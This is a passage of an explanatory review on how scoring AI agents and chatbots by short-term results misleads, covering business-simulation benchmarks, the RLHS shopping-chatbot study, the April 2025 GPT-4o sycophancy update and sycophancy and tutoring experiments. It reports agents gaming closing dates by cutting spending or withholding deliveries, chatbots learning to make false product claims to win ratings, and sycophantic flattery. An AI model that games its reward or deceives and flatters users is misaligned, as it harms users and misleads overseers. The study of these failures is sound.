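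Noe and Young extend the argument to people whose job is to prevent disasters. In their first example, a scientist has a 1% chance of making a valuable invention, but only with extra effort that costs the scientist £10,000. A £1 million bonus for the invention is enough to motivate that effort, and it costs the firm £10,000 on average. In their second example, a bank's risk manager can prevent a 1% chance of collapse with the same effort. Being lazy reduces the chance of a collapse-free year only from 100% to 99%, so the bonus must again be £1 million, but now the bank pays it every year.

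Building a good record without skill is much harder when failures are frequent or independent. If an AI advisor gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, 100,000 conversations should produce about ten cases, possibly within days. A fund manager has only one record, while an AI system can build thousands at once. The extra records help expose failures only if someone traces the harm back to the advice.

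It also fails when everyone's losses have the same cause. An adviser that tells households in a valley to skip flood insurance saves them all money until the year of the flood, however many it advises. In Lo's financial example, a shock with a 0.1% chance in each period hits two funds at once. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary fluctuations, the correlation between the funds' returns is about 0.01 overall but about 0.9 during the shock. A scorer who treats the two funds' quiet years as separate evidence would be badly overconfident.

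### Looking beyond the results

A scorer who can see the manager's positions can assess the fund before a crash. In the $100 million example, the fund holds $110 million just after selling the options, but it also owes options worth $10 million, so it has made no profit. The scorer can also calculate what the fund would lose if the index fell by 20%. In December 1991, a scorer could have learned more about Lo's fund from a few minutes of these calculations than from its next eight years of returns.

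Occasional inspections are easy to evade. Foster and Young note that the manager can make the whole bet in one day and hold ordinary investments for the rest of the year. A year-end list of holdings would look harmless, so the scorer needs a record of every trade.

Even a full list can mislead. Lo designed a second fund that sells no options but trades 500 stocks in a pattern that reproduces the same risk. When one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The pattern copies the sale of a put on ten million shares with a strike of $25, though it looks like bargain hunting. To discover this, the scorer must work out how the fund would trade, and how much it would lose, if the price kept falling.

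A scorer can run a copy of an AI trading agent through a simulated crash, which nobody can do with a human manager. The test is informative only if the agent behaves in the simulation as it would with real money. Clients can also limit what an adviser may do. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that trading restrictions are essential, because a manager who can trade freely can undo the incentives in a performance-based fee.

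A reader can also learn from an adviser's reasoning that it is exploiting the scoring date, for example if an agent writes that it will collect option premiums until the contest closes. But a manager who believes that the market cannot crash would write nothing suspicious. Foster and Young stress that clients lose just as much to managers who deceive themselves as to those who deceive others. The scorer therefore has to check the adviser's estimate of the possible loss as well as its motives.

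## Agents that run a simulated business to a fixed closing date

An AI agent that runs a simulated company can make its record look better than it should, without hidden bets, by cutting spending that would pay off only after scoring ends. It can do this because it usually has the closing date in advance. How much it gains depends on what the scorer counts on the last day.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test to Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that scored language models by the money they accumulated while running a vending machine. Later benchmarks use larger businesses. An agent runs a software startup for 500 days in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an online shop for a year in *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), and a supermarket for 180 days in *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring and Teaching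 Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days.

| Benchmark | What counts on the last day | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Cash | Customers, product quality, reputation |
| SMB Bench | Change in the value of the business, less deductions for unsaleable stock and lost demand | Demand lost after the next 28 days |
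| MerchantBench | Cash, deposit, and money tied up in open orders | Store rating, product listings |
| RetailBench | Cash, stock, and orders on their way | Customer reviews |

Buying $10,000 of stock on the last day lowers an agent's score by $10,000 if only cash counts, but leaves it unchanged if stock is also counted at cost. MerchantBench takes no new orders after day 365 but keeps processing open orders until customers have paid or received refunds, so an agent still bears the refunds on faulty goods it sells in the last week. None of the four benchmarks gives credit for a good reputation at the close.

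A closing total can also hide how an agent reached it. In Fan and colleagues' own benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million in a year, the best result of 18 models, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

### How a startup's spending comes back

The company in CEO-Bench sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends early if its cash falls below zero. Each simulated week, the agent can change prices, advertising, product development, customer support and much else.

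Development spending raises product quality a little each day, with less effect per dollar as the spending grows. Each simulated customer has a minimum quality they will accept at a given price. They reconsider every 30 days, when their bill is due, and cancel if the product is below that minimum. Competitors keep pushing the minimum up, so an agent that stops spending on development will lose customers even if its product stays the same.

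Satisfaction changes more gradually:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × (quality today − minimum quality)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If it were 0.9, a lasting 10-point drop in quality would lower satisfaction by 1 point on the first day and by 6.5 points after ten days. Satisfaction then affects the company's reputation, which multiplies the number of new customers from advertising and word of mouth. Each cancellation damages the company's reputation further.

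An agent that cuts development and support has more cash the same day, but it loses customers over the following month and has a harder time attracting new ones for longer than that. In the last 30 days of the simulation, each customer has only one bill left to pay, so upsetting them after they pay it costs the agent nothing.

### Three models that made money

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. Only three finished above $1 million.

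| | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs | Customers in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | Some until the end |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | None by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | Fell to zero mid-run |

The next best model, Qwen 3.7 Max, finished with $365,000. Ranking by the best run favours models with erratic results. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs went bankrupt around day 190, so a client who used it once would have been more likely to lose everything than to make $10 million.

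All the models did worse than a fixed rule that uses no language model. The rule never changes its prices, targets one group of customers, and spends about $7,000 a day on development and advertising unless cash runs low. It had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues reported the best of 24 versions they tried in the same simulated world, and the rule advertises on the channel that works best for its customers, which the agents had to discover. Steady investment could therefore make good money in this world, but the same rule might do worse in another.

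The rule also doesn't exploit the closing date. It keeps investing until day 500, although the about $200,000 spent in the last month has very little time to pay off.

Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 early on and then lost all of it. Figures from a program it wrote on day 231 show that about 13,700 of the roughly 16,000 customers due for renewal cancelled. Its notes show that it became more passive once it had a cash reserve. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run.

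A cash score gives no value to those remaining customers, but they may not have been worth much here. On day 469, Fable 5's central forecast was that its cash would go from $12.59 million to $12.60 million by day 504, so its customers were bringing in barely more than they cost. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been sensible to let its customer base shrink.

### Closing the startup earlier

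The CEO-Bench paper has no table of daily balances, so it does not show whether the ranking on day 100 or day 250 is the same as on day 500. The run logs that Chen and colleagues released should make that comparison possible.

The few mid-run figures in the text suggest the ranking changed a lot. Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 on day 30, so an agent that had spent almost nothing would have been ahead of the eventual winner. One GPT-5.5 run reached $6.58 million partway through, but the model's best finished run ended with $33,000, which put it in 12th place.

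Chen and colleagues also told agents to maximise their cash over only 50 days, and every model they tested finished below its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But they do not report what the fixed rule would earn in 50 days, and there may have been little profit available because spending takes so long to pay back. The losses still count against the agents, since they could have kept most of the money by spending less.

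### Short deliveries and empty shelves

In SMB Bench, the agent orders produce each morning for walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts. Its conversation restarts every day, so it has to rely on business records and its own notes.

Those records leave out demand the shop couldn't meet. If the shop sold 9 kg of potatoes on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18 kg, but the sales table shows only 9. An agent that orders to match recorded sales will keep running out.

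In 12 of the 18 tasks, restaurants that receive less than they ordered start ordering less. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce an account's volume by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by setting an instruction to buy missing items at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Suppose a restaurant has ordered a crate for $30 that normally costs the wholesaler $20. If the wholesaler buys it locally, it pays about $51 and loses $21. If it leaves the crate out of the delivery, it pays only $1.50 in compensation, which is 5% of the price. Near the end of the quarter, an agent scored on cash alone would do better not to deliver the crate.

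Bansal and colleagues make two deductions to stop this kind of gaming. They write off any closing stock the business could not expect to sell before it spoils. They also deduct 30% of the sales it will lose over the next 28 days because earlier short deliveries have shrunk its orders. If a restaurant's orders have fallen from $200 a day to $80, the deduction is $120 × 28 × 0.3 = $1,008, far more than the agent saves on a few crates. The 28-day limit still leaves out later losses, which would be about 13 times as large over a full year if orders stayed that low.

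The stock write-off changed the ranking in one set of runs. The researchers restored a simulated quarter to its state on day 80 and had a model finish it several times. In the attempt with the largest operating gain, $7,135, the model ordered 3,458 kg of produce in the last five days and lost $808 to the write-off. That attempt ended on $6,276, behind two others that lost only $34 and $50 to the write-off.

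### Ordinary quarters and quarters with delayed costs

SMB Bench's fixed buying rule uses the last 14 days of sales, adjusted for empty shelves, and orders enough stock to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half. Three of the 16 models made more than the rule on average. They are newer than the models in CEO-Bench.

| Average profit per quarter | Ordinary quarters (6 tasks) | Quarters with delayed costs (12 tasks) | All 18 tasks |
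|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |

The two kinds of quarter look identical to the agent on the first day. In the second kind, restaurants react to short deliveries, and in half of those tasks the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Neither happens in ordinary quarters, where Fable 5.2 ranks first of all 16 models. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in the second kind. Opus 5.5 makes slightly more than Carbon in ordinary quarters but about $10,000 less in the second kind. Scores from ordinary quarters alone would give little warning of that gap.

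None of the three leading models beat the rule in every run. A scripted buyer that follows wholesalers' usual practices and protects all the restaurants from the first day made $10,795, much more than any model.

### Training on a daily score

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a model on a much shorter scoring window. They isolated the skill of reordering onions while allowing for empty shelves, and scored each morning's decision separately as a proxy for the quarter's profit. Training reliably raised the daily score on the training business, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. The researchers do not report how much profit fell.

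Their explanation is that the daily score left out how decisions affect one another. Products share a truck, and suppliers charge extra when the total order is too small. Produce bought on Monday is still taking up space and getting older on Thursday. Every order draws on the same cash, so money spent on onions can't be used for an emergency purchase of tomatoes. The daily score encouraged aggressive orders of one item, and in some early prototypes the warehouse refused as many as 306 cases in a quarter for lack of room.

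They then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on end-of-quarter results. The model played to the end of the quarter four times from a saved morning between day 60 and day 85. An attempt earned a reward only if it ended with more profit than an earlier run from the same morning.

On a business it had not seen in training, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model under the same instructions. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be chance. The trained model switched customer protection off about once a quarter instead of six times, but it still lost money because it kept too little stock and spent heavily at the local market. Scoring the whole quarter removed the mismatch between the daily score and the final one, but that was not enough to make the model profitable.

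### Costs that arrived before the deadline

Front-loading to exploit the deadline should raise the agent's own score, but most of the mistakes in these benchmarks lowered it. If a restaurant halves its orders on day 20, the agent loses half its sales to that restaurant for 70 days of the scoring window. An agent trying to exploit the deadline would have good reason to prevent that.

Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries were causing the fall in orders, but it then protected all six accounts within three days in only 12 of those. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and turned on protection on day 71.

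These counts exaggerate the problem for some models. Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra almost every one, so they had less need to discover the connection later. But agents also failed to follow their own plans. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The researchers replayed some of the weeks in which an agent had noted that it should restock, this time placing the orders, and profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

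RetailBench shows a similar pattern in how agents choose suppliers. Each product has five suppliers. The agent can look up their prices but has to infer their quality from returns and reviews. Zhang and colleagues found that agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the best-quality one 21.5% of the time. Choosing at random would pick the best one 20% of the time, so the agents made almost no use of quality.

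Customers returned 6% to 13% of goods in the models' best runs, compared with 2% under a hand-written policy that could see supplier quality. All seven models finished with less than their starting budget of 30,000, and only two kept the shop open for 180 days. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the suppliers, so we don't know how much of the losses came from poor quality. But returns and bad reviews arrived while the shop was still open, so buying cheap goods was a poor way to exploit the closing date.

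Other agents stopped trying. In one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, on the mistaken assumption that removing weak products would send more shoppers to the rest.

### What agents do when the end is near

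There is some evidence that Fable 5 planned around the closing date in CEO-Bench. The program it wrote on day 469 cuts weekly spending on operations and support from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week. It also switches customers to a cheaper, lower-quality version of the product for one week, when only 325 customers had a bill due, compared with 2,300 the week after. Fable 5 expected 92% of the 325 to cancel, but its figures imply that the switch would save about $138,000 in computing costs and lose only $39,000 in payments.

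The two cuts together would have added about $160,000, or just over 1% of the model's final cash. Even if the model carried out the whole plan, the extra cash did not change its rank. The planning was not deceptive either, because the agent's task was to maximise cash on day 500. But the owner of a real company would want to know about the unhappy customers, which a cash score leaves out.

The trained Qwen model also planned for the close of SMB Bench. It wrote in its notes for the last day that it should buy nothing, because deliveries after the close would be worthless. The two deductions do not prevent this, since neither penalises empty shelves the next morning. Training may have strengthened the habit, because in the sets of attempts that produced both winners and losers, the winners ordered about 100 kg less than the losers over the last five days.

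MerchantBench includes a case where an agent's mistaken belief about the closing date affected its behaviour. The instructions said the shop would operate for 365 days. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the closing date as day 285 and stopped filling empty product slots, although 83 days actually remained. It corrected itself only after day 285 had passed.

The agent stopped investing because it thought the close was near, not because anything in the shop had changed. Given that belief, stopping was reasonable. A new product in MerchantBench starts with 20% of normal exposure to shoppers and takes 14 days to reach 100%, so one added three days before the close would sell very little. We would expect this behavior from deliberate planning, but the agent had the wrong date, so its plan could only hurt the score.

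It is one incident in 48 runs, and Shi and colleagues found no common slowdown as the real end approached. GPT-5.6 Sol was active in almost every decision period until February, then in 81% and 77% of them over the last two months. Kimi K2.6, using the same agent software, became more active over those two months. Announcing a different closing date for the same shop would be a more direct test. Chen and colleagues change the date this way in their 50-day version of CEO-Bench, but compare only the cash curves, not the decisions behind them.

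## Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

A program can score an agent that runs a simulated business by counting its money on the last day, but a person who gets advice from a chatbot often rates it before acting on the advice. Developers also train models on such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

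In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small shopping chatbots on the preferences simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation. One chatbot's average rating was close to the maximum, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing.

### Why an early rating is a prediction

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three in stock is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves with nothing. If it claims that one of them is 8K, the customer buys it and leaves pleased. A rating given at that moment depends on how good the customer expects the television to be, and the chatbot created that expectation.

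Liang and colleagues separate two quantities. Let s stand for the facts, such as the television's real resolution, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things go for a customer who acts on z when the facts are s. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s, z)

Both sums run over all the possible facts. The customer's probabilities, b, depend on the customer's state of mind, z, so the chatbot can change them, but the probabilities p come from a source the conversation cannot affect. U depends on z in both sums because advice is supposed to influence what the customer does.

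A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the customer is 95% sure that the false claim is true, its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but its hindsight value is −1. The honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0 on both measures, so it scores lower than the false claim until the television arrives and higher afterwards. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the false claim, even if nobody told the chatbot to sell anything.

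The paper also has a theorem about how much hindsight is enough. If an evaluator sees N further periods of consequences and the discount factor is γ, later consequences can shift a comparison by at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. With γ at 0.9, that fraction is 90% when N is 0, which is how Liang and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF, and just under 5% when N is 28. The theorem assumes the evaluator sees what really happens, so it doesn't cover errors from inaccurate simulations, only those from short windows.

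### Training a chatbot to please its customers

In each shopping task, a customer chooses among three products of the same type, such as televisions or laptops. Every product has a price and eight features, each of which the shop lists as present, absent or not specified. The chatbot sees the whole list, but the customer has to ask about the features.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the shop whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them to train two chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

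The score for the real result, called true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the feature they need. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The researchers used two training methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chatbot keeps writing new answers, and a model trained on the comparisons scores those answers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

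| Method | When the simulated customer judged the service | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | End of conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | End of conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. PPO did more damage than DPO, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument that better optimisation of a flawed reward leads further from what the designer wants, though the two methods also differ in other ways. The chatbots trained with hindsight were much better but still not good, since 0.18 is only a little above what customers would score by leaving without buying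 anything.

The same thing happened when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate judgements also did some damage outside recommendation tasks. On HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers, the 8-billion-parameter model was right on 57% of question-answering items before training, 50% after training on immediate judgements and 58% after training with hindsight.

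### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested whether real people would react the same way by recruiting 200 Americans online and giving each one shopping task. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgements and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also keep or return the product, and their choices determined the regret rate.

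| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are effectively tied, differing by 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.14. A shop that compared the chatbots on these ratings would have found no reason to prefer either. In the hindsight ratings, the gap is 1.06 points, more than five times its standard error.

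Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have done better. The researchers found no such link for the other chatbot. So an immediate rating can be informative about an honest adviser but stop being so once developers train the adviser to raise that rating.

The study was small and artificial. It used only ten scenarios, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with pre-written answers. Participants in the same scenario asked about the same three products, so they do not count as 200 independent tests, although Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios. Nobody spent their own money. Half the participants finished in under five minutes, including learning the outcome, which was a plain statement of whether the product had the feature. People who take career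 advice may wait years for an outcome and then disagree about whether the advice caused it.

### Asking for the rating after a simulated outcome

Training a chatbot on customers' real hindsight would mean waiting for them to use what they bought, and sometimes letting them come to harm. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead. The chatbot advises a customer, who may also be simulated, and the customer decides what to buy. A language model then generates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to be 8K. The evaluator judges the service only after seeing this outcome, and the developer trains the chatbot on that judgement.

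The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. In the example with no 8K television in stock, let q be the chance that the simulator correctly shows the purchase failing. If the evaluator scores a simulated success as 1 and a failure as −1, the false claim earns

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

on average. The honest answer earns 0, so honesty pays whenever q is above one half. A simulator that misses 20% of failures has a q of 0.8, and the false claim earns −0.6.

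But the chatbot's message must not be able to change q. If the simulator processed the conversation and treated the false claim as true 60% of the time, q would be 0.4 and the claim would earn 0.2. Training would then favour whatever wording most often led the simulator to accept false claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt to prevent this.

In a test of a weaker simulator, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model generated the outcomes. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the 70-billion-parameter simulator and −0.71 for training without hindsight. This is encouraging, but the simulator only had to determine whether one product had one feature.

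Longer chains of cause and effect are harder to simulate. Suppose bad advice causes harm through seven steps, and the simulator has a 90% chance of getting each step right. If it predicts a good outcome whenever it gets any step wrong, q is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and the bad advice scores slightly higher than the honest answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture such chains.

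Keeping the message away from the simulator also does not correct mistakes that the two models share. If the adviser and the simulator both wrongly treat two medicines as safe to take together, q is close to zero however the adviser phrases its answer. An adviser can even benefit from a mistake it cannot influence. If the simulator overrates one brand of laptop, training will reward the adviser for steering customers to that brand. And if the simulator checks a television's resolution but never simulates a breakdown, training gives the adviser no reason to avoid unreliable televisions.

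The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, which is another weakness. A chatbot could learn to make excuses in advance, for instance by telling the customer that hardly anyone notices the difference between 4K and 8K.

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is limited evidence, since a model with a true match rate of 74% would match all ten 5% of the time. The participants also chose between the shops based on the conversations, so the check does little to show whether the model judges outcomes as people would.

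### Outcomes that the user never discovers

One of the paper's examples shows a mistake that a customer can miss even in hindsight. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop has two models with them, at $950 and $770. A third model costs $584, but its listing doesn't mention the racks. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements claims that the $584 model has adjustable racks, and the customer buys it. The hindsight-trained chatbot claims that only the $950 model is suitable. The customer buys it, gets adjustable racks and sees no reason to complain, despite having paid $180 too much.

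A longer scoring window would not fix this, because the customer would never find out about the $770 machine. Liang and colleagues also tried what they call oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator has full information. Full information is easy to supply for three dishwashers, but nobody has a list of the careers or marriages a person might have had instead.

User ratings of real conversations have a similar limit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 exchanges that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

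The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the advice, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had written. They were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed. Some of those users had lost money or ended relationships, but most still held the beliefs.

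This would be expected if a hindsight rating helps only when the user recognises the harm. The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify people who had acted against their own values, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that a user expressed elsewhere or years later.

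### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes its reply to a Reddit user who wanted to sell excrement on a stick. The model called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000.

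Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

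Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

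*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees say that A/B testers preferred the update's replies and were more likely to return to it each day. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they favoured the same version. A user can come back every day because the chatbot is pleasant, whether or not its advice works, so extending the scoring window helps little if the score still measures enjoyment.

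The withdrawal came quickly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that vocal users complained right away about the absurd praise, which they could tell was overdone without launching a business to test the advice. The false claims in the shopping study are more dangerous in this respect, because nothing about them looks wrong until the product arrives.

It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI's own account attributes the flattery to several changes. Neither account describes a test in which only the ratings signal changed. Sharma and colleagues found that early preferences don't always have such a strong effect. They took 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless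 replies, to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way barely changed the rate of harmful ones.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, then went back to the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider an extra trial with volunteers, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not explain how, and it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

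Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in science and coding. An A/B test only compares a new version with the current one, so if both flatter users, the test can't show how either compares with an adviser that doesn't.

Average ratings can also hide rare, severe harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. If a chatbot did seriously harm that share of its users, and each of them changed their rating from 5 to 1, the average would fall by less than 0.003 points.

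### Sycophantic advice over one conversation and three weeks

Experiments can isolate sycophancy from the other changes in an update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On a set of Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

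The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In related experiments, participants drafted a message to the other person in an invented conflict. Half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

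All these measurements came straight after the conversation. They show that an early rating can favour advice that makes people less willing to repair a relationship, but they don't show whether the relationships got worse. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right. The comparison also lacks a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the rating gap could therefore come from a dislike of being told off.

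In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

The sycophantic chatbot's ratings stayed high throughout. Its users found it more helpful and understanding than users of the neutral chatbot found theirs, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. Yet they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers found no difference between the groups in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility.

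A developer who collected ratings after every session for three weeks would have had no warning of the harm. Users gave each rating immediately after a conversation, and it covered only that conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm only because they also asked users about their relations with other people. The difference is small, however, and they had registered this measure as exploratory. It also concerns how people felt about their social lives, not whether the chatbot's advice had worked.

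In a separate experiment by the same team, however, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than people who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues asked somewhat different questions, but the larger effects they found may partly reflect how a disapproving chatbot affects people.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Users may therefore knowingly choose pleasant conversation over good advice, and an immediate rating mixes the two.

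A sycophantic adviser can still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, but that talking to it made people's answers more accurate on average when there was a correct answer. Talking to it also brought people's choices closer together, and making the model more sycophantic weakened that effect. The study found little evidence that competition or users' choices push models towards more harmful flattery, which fits poorly with the 54.6% who preferred it in the other experiment. Flattery may do less damage when a question has a correct answer than when someone asks about a quarrel with a friend.

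None of these experiments asked people to rate advice again after living with its results. Such a study looks feasible, because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. A developer could ask users a month later how things went, but would have to include those who had stopped using its chatbot. If 40 of 100 users regret the advice and 20 of them switch to another chatbot, a survey of the remaining 80 would find 20 with regrets, or 25% instead of 40%.

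## Tutors judged on practice problems and on later exams

A chatbot can give a student the right answer and still leave the student worse off, because copying the answer doesn't teach the student how to solve the next problem. A school can score a tutor on the problems students solve with its help, or on how well they later solve problems alone.

### Three groups in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with two AI tutors in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The main sample was 839 students in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the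 exam both counted towards students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, the same window but with GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

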